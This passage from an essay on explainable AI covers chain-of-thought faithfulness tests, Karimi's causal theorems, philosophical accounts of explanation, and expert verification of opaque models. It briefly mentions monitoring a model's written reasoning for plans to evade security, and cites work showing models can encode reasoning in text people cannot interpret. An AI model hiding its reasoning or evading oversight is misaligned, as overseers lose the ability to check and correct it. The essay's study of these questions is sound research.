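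This problem is less serious for the evidence that explanations omit causes. If changing only the gender changes the answer, then gender affected the answer, no matter how many other causes there were.

### When the answer needs the written working

Redundancy also affects tests of written reasoning. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short, added mistakes to them, or reworded them, and checked whether the answer changed. Suppose a model adding 128, 219 and 56 writes that the first two make 347 and the total is 403. We change 347 to 357 and let the model continue from there. If it now writes 413, it used the altered number. If it still writes 403, it may have worked out the total from the question or noticed the mistake.

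Lanham and colleagues found that changing a model's stated reasoning affected its answers much more on some tasks than on others. If the answer stayed the same without the reasoning, they took the reasoning to be post hoc, meaning that it did not produce the answer. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. But a larger model may be able to answer more of the questions without writing out its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions whether the pattern holds beyond the one family of models that Lanham and colleagues tested, and its title suggests that the measure may reflect accuracy instead.

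Defenders of written reasoning accept that when a hint gives the answer, a model can use it without writing anything down, because there is nothing to work out. But if a calculation is too long for the model to do in a single pass through the network, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and these results are causes of the answer. *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*, a 2025 post by Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI models, discusses this subject. Young attributes a similar argument to Baker and colleagues, who distinguish a perfect record of the computation from one that is good enough to reveal dangerous behaviour. The second may be all that someone needs when watching for a complicated plan to evade security.

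This seems right, and it limits what the hint tests show. A model that doesn't mention a professor's influence on a question it could answer at once may still have to write out its working for a much harder task. But the argument covers only what the model has to write. A bias can affect which candidate the model favours before it starts a long and necessary comparison of the candidates' qualifications. Young also cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text that people cannot interpret, so even a necessary step may be unreadable.

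*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's stated reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to check option C and find a sound argument for it. That argument could settle the answer, even though the model would not have looked for it without the hint. The stated reasoning would be incomplete, but what it included would be true.

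Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, test the links between steps instead of looking for a hint. They identify which earlier steps each step logically needs, then measure how much the model's prediction of that step also depends on the others. If 8 of the 10 units of information the model takes from earlier steps come from the needed ones, 20 per cent of the dependence is unfaithful. Some of this may be harmless, since earlier text also sets the notation and style. On mathematical and other multi-step problems, they found that models relied more on steps that weren't logically needed when they were less certain of the answer. Unfaithfulness had only a weak or inconsistent relationship with whether the answer was right, so a correct answer is little evidence that the stated reasoning is faithful.

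Another approach is to compute the answer from the written reasoning. Lyu and colleagues have a language model translate a question into a program, then run the program on an ordinary computer to get the answer. The program is certain to be a cause of the answer, and anyone who can read it can check each step. But the program does not explain why the model translated the question as it did, and many questions, such as who would make the better nurse, have no obvious translation into a program.

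## Must every explanation of an AI system be causal?

Most of the explanations discussed so far are causal. They describe how an AI system's output would change if an input, an internal component or a written reasoning step were different. Karimi argues that explanations have to be causal. In his view, researchers disagree about XAI methods because they have neglected the true causal model, the only thing that could settle which explanations are right. His critics include philosophers who accept non-causal explanations and researchers who think people need something other than an explanation.

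### Six questions and two theorems

Karimi sorts the questions of XAI into three pairs and matches each pair to one of Pearl's levels. His list differs from Gunning's six questions and has nothing about trust or correcting errors.

| Subject | Questions | Pearl's level |
|---|---|---|
| The data | What explains the distribution of the data? What underlying factors generate the data? | Association |
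| The model | How does the model turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? | Intervention |
| A decision | Why does the model make this decision for this input? Why would the decision differ if the input had been different? | Counterfactual |

He defines an answer as accurate and complete if it exactly matches what the true structural causal model predicts. He then proves two theorems.

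- **Sufficiency.** Anyone who has the true model can answer all six questions accurately and completely.
- **Necessity.** Anyone whose model differs from the true one in any equation, or in the probabilities of the outside factors, will get at least one of the six questions wrong.

The first proof covers the questions in turn. The equations and the probabilities of the outside factors together determine how likely each combination of values is, which answers the questions about data. Following the equations from inputs to outputs shows how the model works, and replacing an equation gives the effect of an intervention. Abduction, action and prediction then give the counterfactuals. The theorem assumes that there are no causal loops and no unmeasured common causes.

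The second proof is by contradiction. Suppose a model other than the true one answered all six questions correctly. Karimi assumes that any two models give different answers to at least one question. The true model's answers are correct by definition, so the other model's answer is wrong on any question where the two differ.

### How much do the theorems add?

The necessity theorem follows in one step from the definition and the assumption, but the assumption is not always true. Suppose the true equation for savings is S = 0.3I + U, where I is income, U represents outside factors, and everything is in thousands of dollars. An economist who records the outside factors in dollars, as V, would write S = 0.3I + V/1000. Her equation and probabilities differ from the true ones, but she will answer every question about income and savings correctly. Karimi's wording allows him to exclude such cases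 by restricting the class of models, but the theorem then means little more than that models which give different answers cannot all be right.

Karimi anticipates the objection that his theorems are tautological, and replies that they define an ideal for XAI to approximate. He compares this ideal to the Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest error rate achievable given the probabilities. But we can define an error rate without mentioning that classifier, so it is informative to prove that its error rate is the lowest. Karimi, however, defines accuracy as agreement with the causal model, so someone who doubts that explanations must be causal can accept his proof but reject his definition.

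The theorem also doesn't show that every question requires the true model. A model in which income causes savings and one in which savings cause income can imply the same joint distribution of income and savings. Karimi acknowledges that questions about the data cannot distinguish such models, so a lender that only wants to describe its applicants could use either. Answering a single counterfactual about the lender's software requires even less, because running the software once more is enough.

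His practical advice is more modest than his theorems. He accepts that correlations may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies, and that the causal detail people need depends on what they want to do. For high-stakes decisions he recommends approximate causal models, because a change in conditions usually alters only one mechanism. If the lender raises its threshold, for example, people's savings will still depend on their income in the same way. This is a better argument for causal explanation than the theorems, and it doesn't depend on them.

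### The network or the world?

The "true model" in the theorems is a model of the process that generated the data. In a footnote, Karimi distinguishes it from the predictive model that XAI is meant to explain, but in his proofs he treats the predictive model's inputs, internal units and outputs as variables in the same causal model. A single causal model that covered both the lender's software and its applicants' finances would be enough to answer all six questions, but someone can know exactly how the software works without knowing anything about how people save.

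The proof has a problem with the third question, about how the model turns inputs into outputs. Karimi argues that without the true causal model we could only observe which outputs go with which inputs, and that hidden common causes or reverse causation might mislead us. That is a danger when we study income and savings, but not for anyone who can run the software, because they can set the inputs freely and the score cannot affect the income field the software used to compute it.

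Elsewhere Karimi assigns questions about bias in the environment to a causal model of the world, and questions about architecture to a causal model of the network. One of his examples, "How can I change my loan rejection?", is about a decision and requires both models, because the software sets the threshold and the world determines how much a pay rise would add to the applicant's savings.

### What if, and why this rather than that?

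James Woodward's account of explanation supports Karimi's position without defining explanations as causal from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Woodward requires the outcome to follow from a true causal generalisation and the actual conditions of the case. The generalisation must also show how the outcome would have differed under other conditions, which Woodward calls answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The lender's formula does this because it gives the score for any income and savings.

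This condition excludes irrelevant facts. A man who takes birth control pills will not get pregnant, but the pills do not explain why, since he would not get pregnant without them either.

Woodward's account also allows for explanations that hold only within limits. The force of a spring is proportional to how far we stretch it, until it breaks. The rule still explains the spring's behaviour within its range, though a rule with a wider range would explain more. LIME's weighted sums likewise hold only near one input. On this account, an approximation can explain something without being the true model.

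Psychological research also gives causes a central place. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. It reports that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and expect one or two causes, not all of them. Citing causes works better than citing probabilities, and people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless it is itself explained. People also adapt an explanation to what they think the listener believes.

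Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of insects and spiders. A user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", and the program's explanation is that the animal has eight legs, whereas beetles have six. The contrast makes some facts irrelevant. For example, neither animal has a stinger, so the lack of one cannot explain the choice, although it could if the user had asked why the label was not "bee". But spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings, so the program still has to select which difference to mention.

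*Explainable AI* (2017) points out that a contrast often makes explaining easier, because one can completely explain the difference between two cases without knowing all the causes of either. This is further evidence that an explainer doesn't need the whole causal model. Nor is the whole model enough, since someone must still select from it, as in the example of the gardener and the Queen.

Neither Woodward nor Miller shows that every explanation is causal. Woodward's account does not try to cover non-causal explanations, but it can allow for them. Miller deliberately excludes them from his survey, and gives the example of explaining what someone meant by a remark.

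### Explanations that do not cite causes

The leading theory of scientific explanation in the mid-twentieth century did not mention causes. Its basic idea, according to Woodward's *Explanation*, is that an explanation is a sound deductive argument with a law of nature as an essential premise. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) applies this theory and three later ones to a neural network that classifies breast tissue density in mammograms.

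| Theory | What an explanation contains | Explanation of the mammogram network |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Facts and a law that together imply the outcome | The image, the weights and the rule that the most probable class wins imply the label |
| Inductive-statistical | Facts and a statistical law that make the outcome probable | The training data and procedure make accurate labels probable |
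| Causal-mechanical | Causal processes and their interactions | Signals pass through the layers and combine to produce the label |
| New mechanist | Parts and activities that together produce the outcome | Units receive, process and send signals until the last layer gives the label |

Their argument has three premises. The first is that something is an explanation if it fits one of these four theories, and the second is that all four apply to neural networks. The third is that a bigger network makes the explanation longer but doesn't change how the explanation relates to the outcome, since a deduction from a million premises is still a deduction. They conclude that networks are explainable however complex they are, and that any trade-off is between accuracy and understanding. They use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand, and count LIME and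 SHAP as ways of doing this.

Some philosophers object that an explanation fails if nobody understands it. Erasmus and colleagues reply that understanding depends on the person, so an engineer may understand an account that a patient does not. They hold that being able to explain something is necessary for understanding it but not sufficient. Their position implies that a printout of every weight in a network counts as part of an explanation. DARPA started from the complaint that such printouts were useless to the people who relied on the system. Erasmus and colleagues would say that DARPA was asking for understanding rather than explanation.

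Their argument challenges causal explanation less than it may seem to, because the last two theories are explicitly causal and the deduction in the first row follows the network's computation from cause to effect. A deduction from effect to cause doesn't explain anything. We can deduce that the applicant's income is 50 from the lender's formula, her score of 90 and her savings of 20, but her score is not the reason she earns 50. Erasmus and colleagues know that critics blame such problems on the neglect of causes, and reply that a flawed explanation can still be an explanation. That is reasonable when the flaw is an irrelevant premise, but the deduction from her score doesn't explain her income at all.

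Mathematics offers better examples. Suppose an engineer wants a points system that approves applicants who have savings or a guarantor, but not both. No choice of points and threshold will work, and a short proof explains why. An applicant with neither scores zero and must be rejected, so the threshold must be above zero. Savings and a guarantor must each be worth enough points to reach the threshold alone. An applicant with both therefore scores at least twice the threshold and is wrongly approved.

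The proof explains why every such system fails, whatever data the engineer uses to train it. A defender of causal explanation could point out that the proof can also be used to answer a what-if question, since a network with an extra layer could do the job. But the proof does not cite a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Strevens holds that all explanation is causal, while Marc Lange and Robert Batterman are among those who have challenged the idea. If the proof counts as an explanation, then not every explanation of an AI system is causal. But it explains what a whole class of systems can do, whereas a refused applicant wants to know about one decision.

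### Should we explain opaque models at all?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for high-stakes decisions we should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Her reasons are that a separate explanation may misdescribe the model without the user knowing, that mistakes in areas such as health care and criminal justice do serious harm, and that interpretable models can often be about as accurate as opaque ones. In one of her examples, which Afroogh and colleagues recount, a method produced almost identical explanations for why a picture of a dog might be a husky and why it might be a flute.

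*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. This rule would probably eliminate nearly all black boxes from such decisions, because the proof is hard to give. An engineer who has tried a hundred decision trees without matching the black box's accuracy has not shown that the next one would fail.

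Opponents can question Rudin's claim about accuracy, which is better supported for tabular data than for images or language. Her argument is also weaker against an exact statement about one case than against a simple model that approximates a complex one.

Interpretable models are compatible with causal explanation. They make the causes of their outputs easier to find, since people can read those causes directly from the model. They don't reveal causes in the world, as Lipton's example of the misleading weight on vaccination shows.

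### Verification instead of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues go further and argue against trying to explain opaque models to users. They argue that a faithful explanation of a complex model is too complicated for most users, and that a simple one is unfaithful or incomplete. They also cite evidence that explanations do not help people judge when to trust a system. In a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, a biased AI system with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help clinicians notice the bias. Another study found that people trusted genuine explanations about as much as ones that contained no useful information.

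They propose that experts should test AI systems instead, using standard protocols, review panels, audits and certificates. Users would rely on these experts, as patients rely on doctors and pharmacists. They compare this to the use of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have taken safely for decades although scientists do not fully understand how it works.

They also extend their argument that a completely faithful explanation would leave no black box to explain. If the explaining model is incomplete, they say, we need a third model to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on forever. But an incomplete explanation doesn't need another model to explain it. A street map leaves out most of a city, but we can still check it by walking around. In the same way, we can run a simple model and the original on the same inputs and measure how often they agree.

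The comparison with medicine is more persuasive, but it only supports testing without knowing the mechanism. A randomised trial is still an intervention, and its result is that the drug causes recovery. Comparing an AI system's outputs with past records is weaker evidence. Afroogh and colleagues mention a model for predicting sepsis that turned out to rely on hospital workflow patterns rather than the biology of the disease. Such a model could pass every test at one hospital and fail at another with different routines. If the experts knew which features caused its predictions, they would know what to test.

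Verification also gives individuals less than an explanation can. If a lender's software is certified as right 95 per cent of the time, a refused applicant still does not know whether her refusal was among the 5 per cent of wrong decisions, or what she could change. Afroogh and colleagues include contesting incorrect decisions among the aims of XAI, but experts who certify a system as a whole do not necessarily review each refusal. Other risks that Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge include bottlenecks, biased experts, capture by powerful interests, and a new divide between people with and without access to expert guidance.

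The paper rejects explaining opaque models to end users, especially with stand-in models, but it does not reject causal explanation. One of its main complaints is that XAI presents correlations as causes, and causes in the model as causes in the world. It supports continued research for developers on the inner workings of models, including how a network's parts affect one another. Karimi is one of the paper's authors, and the two positions are compatible if researchers look for causes and users rely on tested systems.

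Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*. They regard saliency maps as debugging tools, which may help a researcher improve a classifier but do little to help a lay user understand its mistakes. They still want systems to give users explanations that take account of what each user already knows. They cite a 1983 BBC interview in which the physicist Richard Feynman, asked why magnets repel each other, said that his answer would depend on what the interviewer already understood and that each answer could lead to another question.

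### Judging explanations by their use

Pragmatic interpretability, which Google DeepMind's team adopted in 2025, judges methods by measurable results instead of by how completely they explain a model. Its proponents argue that people want explanations for practical purposes, such as preventing a dangerous answer, and that we can measure directly whether a method helps. If it does, we don't need to wait for a full account of the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues trace this approach to earlier philosophy and XAI research, but doubt that success on a test always carries over to real use.

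On the pragmatic view, useful work does not require complete understanding. The view leaves room for causal explanations, and for explanations to lay users if they turn out to help. It also depends on causal evidence, because claiming that a method helps engineers prevent dangerous answers implies that they would have prevented fewer without it. Testing that claim requires a comparison with engineers who did not use the method.
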